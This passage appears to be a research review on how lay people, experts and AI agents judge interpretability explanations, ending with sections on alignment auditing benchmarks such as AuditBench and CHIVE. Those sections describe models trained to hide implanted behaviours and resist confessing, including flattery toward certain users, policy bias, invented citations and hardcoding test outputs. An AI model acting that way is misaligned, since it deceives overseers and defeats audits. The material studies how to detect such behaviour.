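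These raters were also a select group, since only people who had completed at least 2,000 earlier jobs on the site, with an approval rate of at least 99%, could take part. They did at least five practice trials and got feedback on every trial. The analysis includes 76,000 of the answers. It leaves out about 35% of all answers because they failed checks, including whether the worker had understood the practice trials and spotted obvious answers, and some others because they came from people who had taken part twice. The published scores therefore describe careful crowd workers with some training, and a random member of the public would probably do worse.

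The researchers and other members of their laboratory served as raters only in a pilot. They noted that such data would be of high quality because everyone understood the task. In the pilot, InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist manipulated images differed by an average of 10 percentage points, which the researchers treated as the smallest difference of practical importance. In the main study, they found no difference of practical importance between any of the nine models. Perhaps informed raters can distinguish models that crowd workers can't. But the researchers ran the pilot to decide how many units to test, and small samples often give exaggerated differences.

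Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the models. Normally, one of the two new photographs is among the most strongly activating in the whole dataset and the other is among the least. In the harder versions, the photographs came from less extreme positions, such as the 99th or 95th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic images it fell close to chance in a harder version. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

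The 2020 comparison of experts and lay participants used the easiest photographs available. Only crowd workers took the harder versions, which used less extreme photographs. Experts might stand out most on those, as fingerprint examiners did on lookalikes.

### A score that predicts the crowd

With so many human answers available, the next step was to do without people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the rater with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two pictures look and that its developers tuned on human judgments. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of reference images E. The program compares each new photograph with the strongly activating set E⁺ and the weakly activating set E⁻:

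Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly, q⁻ is the other one, and σ turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that crowd workers had scored. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

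The predicted scores correlate with the crowd's at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole models. Because only 30 people had judged each unit, chance variation in their answers would have limited even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82 for individual units. The researchers also gave 236 new crowd workers units that nobody had tested, half with very high predicted scores and half with very low ones. As predicted, the workers found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring ones hard.

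This success suggests why expertise made so little difference in 2020. DreamSim only compares pictures, without any information about the unit or the network. If visual similarity predicts almost perfectly which units people will find easy, most raters are probably solving the task by visual matching, which people without technical training already do well. The evidence is indirect, since a correlation across units doesn't show that people and the program choose the same photograph in each trial.

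Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human raters. The program imitates crowd workers, so its scores estimate how well they would match photographs for those units. The scores don't measure what a specialist could learn from the same material. In one network, the average score was above chance even before training, apparently because the units responded to colour. It peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Units that respond to simple colours and shapes are easy to match by eye but may be of little interest to an auditor.

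### Solving the task by elimination

Raters can also do well on the photograph trial without working out what the unit responds to. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) calls one version of this a semantic confound. Suppose the strongly activating images show vehicles, the weakly activating ones show monkeys, and the two new photographs show a tram and a monkey. Anyone can choose the tram by sorting the pictures into familiar categories, and they will be correct whether the unit responds to trams, the colour yellow or straight metal edges.

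A few participants in the original experiment told Borowski and colleagues that the right choice was trivial if they could recognise the weakly activating photograph. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had got a trial right and could not explain how. Elimination may partly explain these correct answers. It would also have narrowed any gap between experts and lay participants, because both groups can recognise ordinary subjects such as a monkey or a tram.

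To reduce the confound, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. When there weren't enough, they used broader categories, such as dogs instead of a single breed. They ran the test on ResNet-50 with and without this control. Some participants saw images for single neurons, and others for directions found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

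| | Single neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no control | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, with control | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with control | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If raters had depended heavily on categories, the control should have lowered both scores. The score for neurons fell by 2.6 points, but the score for learned directions rose by 1.6. Different people took the two versions, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so these changes are barely distinguishable from noise. Either the confound had little effect or the control didn't remove it. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials themselves and concluded that the control had only partly worked.

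The 2026 test with uninformative reference images, by Colin and colleagues, measured the value of elimination more directly. Elimination raised accuracy above chance by about 10 percentage points for ResNet-50 (62 people, 95% confidence interval for accuracy 58.1% to 62.0%) and about 4 points for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 51.3% to 55.9%). Both intervals exclude chance accuracy. The researchers did not test experts, so nobody knows whether elimination helps experts more or less than it helps crowd workers. The clicking and naming tests introduced in the same paper have no wrong option to rule out.

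### Careless answers and one-sided questions

Crowd workers also make mistakes unrelated to neural networks. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". They showed each of 300 images to nine workers and asked whether it contained a given concept. About 13% of the answers disagreed with the dataset's labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, because many photographs in the dataset show more than one prominent object. But most people can recognise a lizard, so carelessness probably explains much of the remaining disagreement.

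An error rate of 13% causes serious problems when a concept is rare, just as false alarms do when an auditor looks for rare faults. If ten of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, about 94% of a typical worker's "lizards" would be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined several answers with Bayes' rule. If a of m workers say that the concept is present, the probability that it really is present is

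P = β(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ / [β(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ + (1 − β)ηᵃ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵃ]

Here η is the error rate and β is how common the concept is. With η at 13% and β at 1%, a majority vote would accept a lizard when two of three workers report one, even though the probability that a lizard is present is only 6%. If all three report it, the probability rises to 75%. Fewer raters could be enough if they were more careful. If two people with an error rate of 3% both reported a lizard, the probability would be 91%. Like averaging, the formula does not correct a mistake that most raters share.

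Oikarinen and colleagues object more fundamentally to the usual test of descriptions, in which raters see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether a description fits them. The test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. If a neuron responds only to golden retrievers, the description "dog" fits all its top images and gets a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to most dogs. An expert also can't use the test to check whether the neuron responds more weakly to something else.

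The researchers instead measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all the images. Labelling every image would cost about $600 per description, so they mostly showed workers images that activate the neuron or that SigLIP, a vision-language model, rates as likely to contain the concept, and then corrected for this selection. They also used Bayes' rule to reduce the number of answers needed. Together, these methods cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720. On the corrected measure, the best descriptions came from a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. These scored higher than free-form descriptions written by recent language models.

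### Newer models and machine raters

Colin and colleagues (2026) applied the clicking and naming tests to six newer vision models. The 377 participants were native English speakers from a crowdsourcing site. They had to pass at least four of six practice trials and spent 10 to 13 minutes on the study. In the clicking test, where a click on a spot of average activation scores 50, the two models trained on labelled photographs had median scores of 86 and 80. The four foundation models, trained on broader data for general use, scored between 71 and 80, each below the labelled-data model of the same size.

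One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that foundation models have learned "superhuman" features, which work well but don't correspond to anything people readily recognise. But the participants were novices, and an image that makes no sense to a novice may make sense to someone with practice, as X-rays do. Scores were lowest for models whose features respond to large, diffuse areas of a picture (ρ = 0.91 between how concentrated a model's features are and its clicking score). Radiologists can pick up some signs of cancer that have no definite location, so diffuse features might be a good place to test whether training helps. These features might equally have no clear meaning for anyone, and a test with only lay raters can't distinguish the two possibilities.

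Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a model's ability and its interpretability, and concluded that the two have little to do with each other. This conclusion has the same weakness as the 2020 finding on expertise. With only six models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of almost 0.9 to be significant, and their correlations between accuracy at classifying photographs and the three measures of interpretability ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. The automated score had a correlation of about the same size with accuracy across 835 models, and its developers concluded that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable.

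When the network being studied is a language model, the rater is usually another language model. Since 2023, researchers have used one model to describe the units of another, although follow-up work questioned whether the descriptions were correct. People now mainly check the machine rater, and they are often lay people too, as in *C²R*. A machine rater that detected what only a specialist would notice could score worse on such a check, because its answers would differ from those of the lay raters.

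Lay people, an expert and a program have each judged whether learned directions are easier to interpret than single neurons. In the 2024 experiments by Colin and colleagues, crowd workers scored 4 to 9 points higher with learned directions. Colin and colleagues cite an earlier study of a language model in which one of its authors rated 162 neurons and learned directions, using examples from across the whole range of activation, and found the learned directions much more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues used their automated score to compare sparse autoencoders with the original units of a vision model and found no systematic difference. The networks, the methods for finding directions and the tasks all differed, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the raters. Researchers would have to give the same features to all three kinds of rater to find out how much the rater matters.

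## How novices and experts judge explanations of AI decisions

Outside research on single features, people mostly use explanations to decide whether to accept an AI model's decision, for example that an X-ray shows a tumour. Ratings of an explanation show whether people find it convincing, and a quiz about the model shows whether they understand the model. To find out whether people work better with the explanation, researchers have to set a real task and compare them with people who don't have the explanation.

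People can do well at the task without understanding the model. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers correct errors made by CLIP, a vision-language model. In one task, words written on a picture misled CLIP, and in the other, CLIP predicted a lower-status job when the person pictured was a woman instead of a man. A web tool listed the sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to each prediction and let participants set a feature's activation anywhere from zero to double its original value.

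All eight participants corrected both kinds of error, including some who had not worked out what was causing them. The true label was on the screen, so they could switch features off until the right answer appeared. As participants pointed out, a correction found this way may fail on the next picture. Six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes, not only on whether an explanation sounded plausible.

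### Reading SHAP charts

SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation tools, divides a prediction f(x) among the model's inputs:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

φ₀ is the model's average prediction and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. To calculate φᵢ, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when input i is added, and averages this change over every possible order. Suppose a model gives passengers on the *Titanic* an average survival chance of 40%. For one passenger, it predicts 70% given only her sex, 60% given only her ticket class and 80% given both. Sex adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its contribution is 25 points. Ticket class adds 20 or 10, so its contribution is 15. The average and the two contributions add up to the prediction of 80%.

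In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 23 data scientists a model of *Titanic* survival and a set of SHAP charts. The participants read a tutorial, thought aloud while exploring the data, the model and the charts, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The 11 novices got 80.9% right and the 12 experts got 74.2%. The two groups were about equally confident, with novices at 5.95 and experts at 6.1 on a seven-point scale.

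The gap is less than one question. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour, so the quiz does not show that novices understood the charts better.

The two groups also overlap. Experts were people who scored at least 67% on a 31-question test of AI literacy, but the researchers could reclassify anyone whose interview suggested a different level. They describe reclassification as rare, yet seven of the 11 novices scored above 67% and one of the experts scored 45%. One novice scored 94% and had more than three years of job experience. The experts averaged just under two years in their jobs, far less than the radiologists and fingerprint examiners in most studies of perceptual skill.

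Participants' behaviour during the session is more informative than their scores. Novices studied each chart closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the charts before answering. This helped them with the quiz and led them to unusual cases that experts overlooked. But they rarely checked the data by other means, and they treated SHAP's output as the truth about the model. They also made up stories to fit the charts, such as that passengers with expensive tickets probably had more lifeboats. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, the reverse of what happened on the *Titanic*, and then took a single prediction as confirmation.

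Experts began with the data and their own hypotheses. They asked how SHAP calculates its values, wrote code to check its results and worried that small changes to the model could alter the explanation. They preferred dense charts that let them draw their own conclusions, while novices found these cluttered and tended to misread them at first. But experts often studied one chart closely, skimmed similar ones and relied on their first impression.

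Several experts also noticed signs of bias in the charts and blamed SHAP, when the problem lay in the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts had helped to reveal it. Blaming SHAP would be a serious mistake for an auditor, because it means dismissing evidence of a faulty model as a fault in the tool.

The quiz mostly tested careful chart reading, which suited the novices. No question required noticing that a SHAP explanation was misleading, so the experts' caution had little chance to raise their scores. A test with some deliberately wrong explanations would show whether that caution is useful or only slows them down.

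### A quiz that was too easy

Expertise can also seem unimportant because nearly everyone answers nearly every question correctly. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application whose charts show which words influenced a language model's output and how information passes through the model's features. A second AI model describes each chart in plain language. The participants were 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. They answered three multiple-choice questions on each of three pages.

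Novices scored 95%, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that their system reduced barriers to understanding. But with only 18 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The average novice missed less than half a question out of nine, which left experts almost no room to do better. The study also had no comparison group without the written descriptions, so it can't show that the descriptions closed a gap between novices and experts.

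A reader can understand a description and still learn something false from it. Eidt and Feldhus automatically checked the claims in ELIA's descriptions against the underlying data. For one kind of heatmap, nine of 68 claims failed.

### Knowing the subject instead of the model

Subject-matter experts may judge an explanation mainly by whether it fits what they already know. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, 2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or inedible. Some were mushroom specialists, including professional mycologists and experienced amateurs. The others were students who had a background in data analysis or came from the social sciences and humanities. Everyone saw the same slides, which explained the model with SHAP charts, simple rules and examples of changes that would reverse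 a prediction.

The specialists used the slides to judge the data. All of them said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and many wanted more data about where the mushrooms grew. Their doubts were reasonable because, although the model was 99.97% accurate, many of its training records were artificially generated from a smaller set of real observations. But when a chart contradicted what they knew about mushrooms, specialists tended to stop interpreting it rather than try to work out how the model had produced the result.

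That reaction is understandable in a mushroom picker but would be a mistake in an auditor. If a model has learned something false, an accurate explanation of it should contradict what an expert knows, and the auditor is looking for those contradictions.

Most students focused on the charts' colours, legends and layout, and only a few asked whether the data matched real mushrooms. Some said they would trust the AI over their own extensive knowledge of mushrooms. Students who were good at reading charts did not interpret the explanations noticeably better than those who weren't. No group fully understood how the model worked, even though the specialists and the technically trained students described the explanations as fairly understandable.

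### Stricter marks from experts

Experts are also harder to convince when explanations are about a network's internal parts. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses stored statistics to answer questions such as which parts of a network respond to smiling faces. For each of two image networks, nine people rated answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The table shows their average ratings.

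| Raters | Network that generates faces | Network that classifies photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Intermediates | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |

Experts gave lower average marks than beginners for every quality. Each network had nine raters spread over three levels of expertise, so one or two harsh raters could have produced much of this gap. The language models Claude Opus and GPT-5.1 also rated the answers about the face network, and their averages of 4.60 and 4.25 were higher than the human beginners' average.

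Chouman and colleagues call the experts' scepticism appropriate, but the study doesn't establish that the experts' lower marks were more accurate. An automated check found that more than 94% of answers quoted the stored statistics correctly, which gives little support to the lower marks for correctness. But an answer can contain the right numbers and a bad interpretation of them, which the experts may have noticed.

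Whatever the right level of strictness, the raters hardly agreed on individual answers. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.066 for one network and 0.060 for the other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the number of raters whose average would reach a reliability of 0.8 is

k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.06) / [0.06 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 63

The study's nine raters reached a reliability of only 0.35 to 0.38. Few laboratories could find 63 interpretability experts to rate one set of explanations.

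The gap between the groups is too small to explain the low correlation, which Chouman and colleagues attribute to stricter standards among experts rather than random disagreement. Strictness could lower the correlation in principle, because their version of the coefficient counts differences in strictness as disagreement. For the face network, two raters gave the same mark 32% of the time and differed by at least two points 22% of the time, so strictness and noise together must have had a variance of at least 0.66. If the three groups were equally large, the differences between their averages account for only about 0.05 of this, and removing them would raise the correlation from 0.066 to about 0.07. For the other network, the correlation would rise from 0.060 to about 0.07.

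The paper also argues that raters agreed on which qualities were better and which were worse. It cites Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 and isn't affected by how strict each rater is. W was 0.26 for the face network and 0.083 for the other. Nine people ranking seven qualities at random would average a W of 1/9, or 0.11, so the raters agreed slightly on the first network and no more than chance on the second. Of the seven qualities, trustworthiness got the third-highest mark from beginners for the second network's answers, but the second-lowest from experts. Even a high W would show only that raters ranked the seven qualities similarly, not that they agreed on which answers were better.

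The paper also reports that 76% to 78% of pairs of marks were within one point of each other. Raters could agree that often by marking at random, without reading the answers. Suppose each rater gives a 5 to 35% of the answers, a 4 to 39%, a 3 to 18% and a 2 to 8%. Their average mark is 4.01, close to the real average, and any two of them are within a point of each other 76% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was also close to zero, so exact matches were about as common as they would be by chance.

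Experts in this small group were stricter, but this explains almost none of the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may arise because the answers were very similar in quality, since the same system wrote them all from the same kind of data. If the answers were more varied, far fewer than 63 raters might be enough.

### Overruling the AI when it is wrong

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues measured whether explanations improve people's work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers experienced in quality control each looked at 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. About half of the workers also saw a heatmap of where the model suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50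 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score, and some also saw a heatmap.

The researchers repeated the factory task online with 288 non-experts recruited through a crowdsourcing site. In the table, d′ measures how well people distinguished the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. It is calculated from the average rates in the other rows.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
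| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Non-experts, factory task: wrong predictions overruled | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| Non-experts, factory task: correct predictions followed | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Non-experts, factory task: d′ | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
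| Radiologists: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: d′ | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the factory task, heatmaps helped both the expert workers and the non-experts, but which group they helped more depends on the measure. The share of wrong AI predictions that people overruled rose by 13 points among non-experts and by 10.5 points among workers, who had less room to improve. The share they failed to overrule fell by about three quarters among workers and two fifths among non-experts.

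Heatmaps raised the study's main measure, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faulty and on sound boards), by 7.7 points for workers and 6.3 for non-experts. The gap between these gains was well within the margin of error. Even with heatmaps, non-experts reached only 87.6%, slightly below the 88.6% of workers without them. They would have done better by always accepting the AI's verdict, since the model alone reached 95.6%. Workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3%, and almost three quarters of them beat the model.

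The online group probably did better than lay people in general would. Of the 861 people who started the online experiment, including some who worked without any AI, only half are in the analysis. The rest dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or did obviously careless work.

Radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose with heatmaps, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but this was because they became more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their d′ hardly changed. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Because the AI was usually right, agreeing with it more often improved their average. In an audit, agreeing more often could be harmful if the few wrong outputs were the ones that mattered.

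All the figures for overruling the AI rest on very few errors. The model's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The average non-expert therefore overruled about 4.0 of five wrong predictions with a heatmap and 3.3 without one. The average radiologist overruled about 2.5 with a heatmap and 2.9 without one. Many people judged these cases, but other errors might have been easier or harder to catch, and one or two misleading heatmaps could explain the drop among radiologists.

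Differences between the tasks may also explain why radiologists overruled fewer errors with heatmaps while factory workers overruled more. Every factory participant had a picture of a faultless board, and faultless boards of one type all look the same, so anyone could check a marked spot against the picture. Healthy lungs differ from person to person, so a radiologist has to judge a marked spot from memory and training. For this reason, Senoner and colleagues ran the online version only with circuit boards. An auditor looking at an unfamiliar feature usually has no faultless version to compare it with, so the auditor's position is closer to the radiologist's.

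Trust did not follow accuracy. When people who had seen heatmaps were asked afterwards whether they could trust the AI, non-experts gave an average answer of 5.8 out of 7, factory workers 5.0 and radiologists 4.1. Participants in the factory task also rated whether the system gave clear explanations for its outputs. Factory workers with heatmaps gave it 5.04, and non-experts without heatmaps gave it 4.99, although they had seen only a number.

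## What auditors extract from model internals

The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study had an X-ray, an AI score and a clear question about what the X-ray showed. An auditor of a whole model must also decide what questions to ask. Most recent experiments on model auditing use AI agents as auditors, because skilled people are scarce and can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. When an audit fails, the internals may contain too little useful evidence, or the auditor may be using that evidence poorly.

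### The steps of an audit

An auditor begins by looking for anything odd, whether by talking to the model about many subjects, reading its training data if they are available, or examining its internals. Something odd can suggest a hypothesis, which the auditor then has to test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested the hypothesis, and the results supported it.

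A good test includes cases where the behaviour should not appear. One of the models in *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that suspected this compared how the model treated users from different AI companies. If the model had praised everyone, the agent would have had to drop the special-treatment hypothesis and consider whether the model flatters all users.

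Auditors also have to reject false leads. Models have odd habits that nobody implanted, and some tools produce misleading evidence. One such tool adds a fixed direction to the activations to make the model more honest. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents wasted effort investigating those faults.

In the bottled-water case, the internals helped the agent search, but it still had to confirm the suspicion by other means. A tool can therefore be useful to an auditor even if its output proves nothing, as long as it suggests a question the auditor would not otherwise have asked.

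### Fifty-six models with implanted behaviours

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Researchers gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing references about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that described it. Then they trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used only examples of evasive answers, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, type of training data and method of preventing confessions.

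The auditor is an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. According to the March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench*, the agent keeps a log and a list of suspected behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits ten guesses, and another AI model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, and every success rate in the table covers 896 runs.

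| What the agent had besides chat | Needs model internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

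The three most successful tools make the model write something other than an ordinary answer. In text completion, it continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words the agent has chosen. With scaffolding, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent receives all the results. The March announcement gave a success rate of about 37% for chat alone, slightly higher than the paper's current figure.

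Tools that read or change a model's internals helped mainly with easy targets. On models trained on documents and hidden by the milder method, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and hidden the same way, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models hidden by the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

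A sparse autoencoder made a large difference in one case, where a model had been trained to be sceptical about laws regulating AI. The model showed this scepticism only when someone brought up particular legislation. The auditing agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the autoencoder. The tool listed features described as relating to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

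If the sparse autoencoder made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But this is one of 672 comparisons in AuditBench between chat alone and chat with a tool, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. The features were relevant, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Even so, the agent did not need internals to find this behaviour, because scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs.

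The agent reads short descriptions of features rather than interpreting activations itself. Lay and machine raters score the same kind of description in tests of single features. The researchers also had another AI model filter out features about grammar and moments when the active features had no common theme. An auditor's success with a sparse autoencoder therefore depends on the quality of the descriptions and the filter as well as the auditor's skill.

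AuditBench also measures only part of that skill. All of its models are faulty, so it doesn't test whether an agent would raise a false alarm about a sound one. An agent can also submit nine wrong guesses about a model and still succeed if the tenth is right. A company that received ten suspicions about each of its models would have to investigate all of them.

### The tool-to-agent gap

The researchers also tested the tools without an agent investigating the model. In one test, Haiku 4.5 was given a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a stronger model was told the behaviour and judged whether each output revealed it or gave a clear enough clue to it. Some tools did well in such tests but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap may be hindsight, since a judge who knows the answer can recognise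 clues that would mean little to anyone else. The researchers suggest three causes.

One problem is that agents don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs with unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called the tool. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours of the models trained on documents, but an agent with the unscaffolded version found them only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway, so they learned nothing new.

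Tools can also distract the agent. Petri holds many conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. Its summaries helped the agent recognise models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries). But they made the agent worse at recognising models with an excessive concern for animal welfare (37 of 64 runs, compared with 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never considered.

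The third cause is that agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The agents had sparse autoencoder features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

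All three causes suggest that the auditor lacked skill. Scaffolding supports this explanation, because it raised the success rate of text completion from about 35% to 58% without giving the agent a new kind of access. But scaffolding also supplies far more text from the model, so part of the gain could come from the extra evidence. AuditBench tested only one agent, Haiku 4.5, which is weak by current standards, and a more capable one might have closed the gap without help.

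### Stronger evaluators and natural behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger evaluators on behaviour that nobody had implanted. It introduced CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent looks for unexpected answers from a language model and edits the prompt to find out what causes them. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

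These experiments provided a test with known answers. An evaluator reads a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some evaluators could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations. The three tools were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; and a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features.

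The table shows the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. The area is the chance that an evaluator gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that did not.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
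| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any evaluator's performance, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. If the usual assumptions hold, the natural-language autoencoder reduced Gemini's d′ from about 1.2 to 0.6. The researchers also rewrote the instructions by hand, varied the number of requests and ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to search for better prompts and settings, but none of this worked. The result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

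The tools did influence the evaluators. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became less likely to predict that an edit would matter, but no better at telling which edits did. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 before and 1.2 after, while c rises from 0 to about 0.3. The irrelevant lesson on faces had a similar effect on fingerprint examiners.

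In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, Opus concluded that the name came from Gemma's general knowledge. Opus lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but the change eliminated the behaviour. In other cases the descriptions helped, for instance by showing that Gemma had memorised an association between a piece of code and a wrong explanation.

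Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed mainly because their outputs seldom connect cause and effect. The outputs usually mention the part of the prompt that the edit changes and the resulting behaviour, but the evaluator can already see both in the conversation. For the natural-language autoencoder, an AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that mattered. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that did not, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the area under the curve by only 0.001.

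This suggests that the evaluator's skill was not the main limit on this task, since even an expert can't extract a causal relation from a description that doesn't contain one. However, the judge that looked for clues was also a language model, and it may have missed some that a trained reader would notice. Karvonen and colleagues did not test human specialists or train an evaluator on the tools' outputs paired with the right answers.

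They did train models to make the same predictions from the conversation alone. One was Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on 36,824 edits to its own prompts, each labelled with the right answer. On new edits, its area under the curve was within about 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. In a separate comparison, another small model trained on the same examples predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen had drawn on special access to its own internals. Training on labelled examples improved these evaluators substantially, while access to activations had not improved the predictions of much stronger ones.

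Similar tools may have helped in other audits because of the type of behaviour those audits targeted. Training a model to have a hidden behaviour tends to leave something in its activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. When researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can often find it by looking for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural mistake is usually part of the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out. Practice on implanted faults may therefore be poor preparation for auditing an ordinary model.

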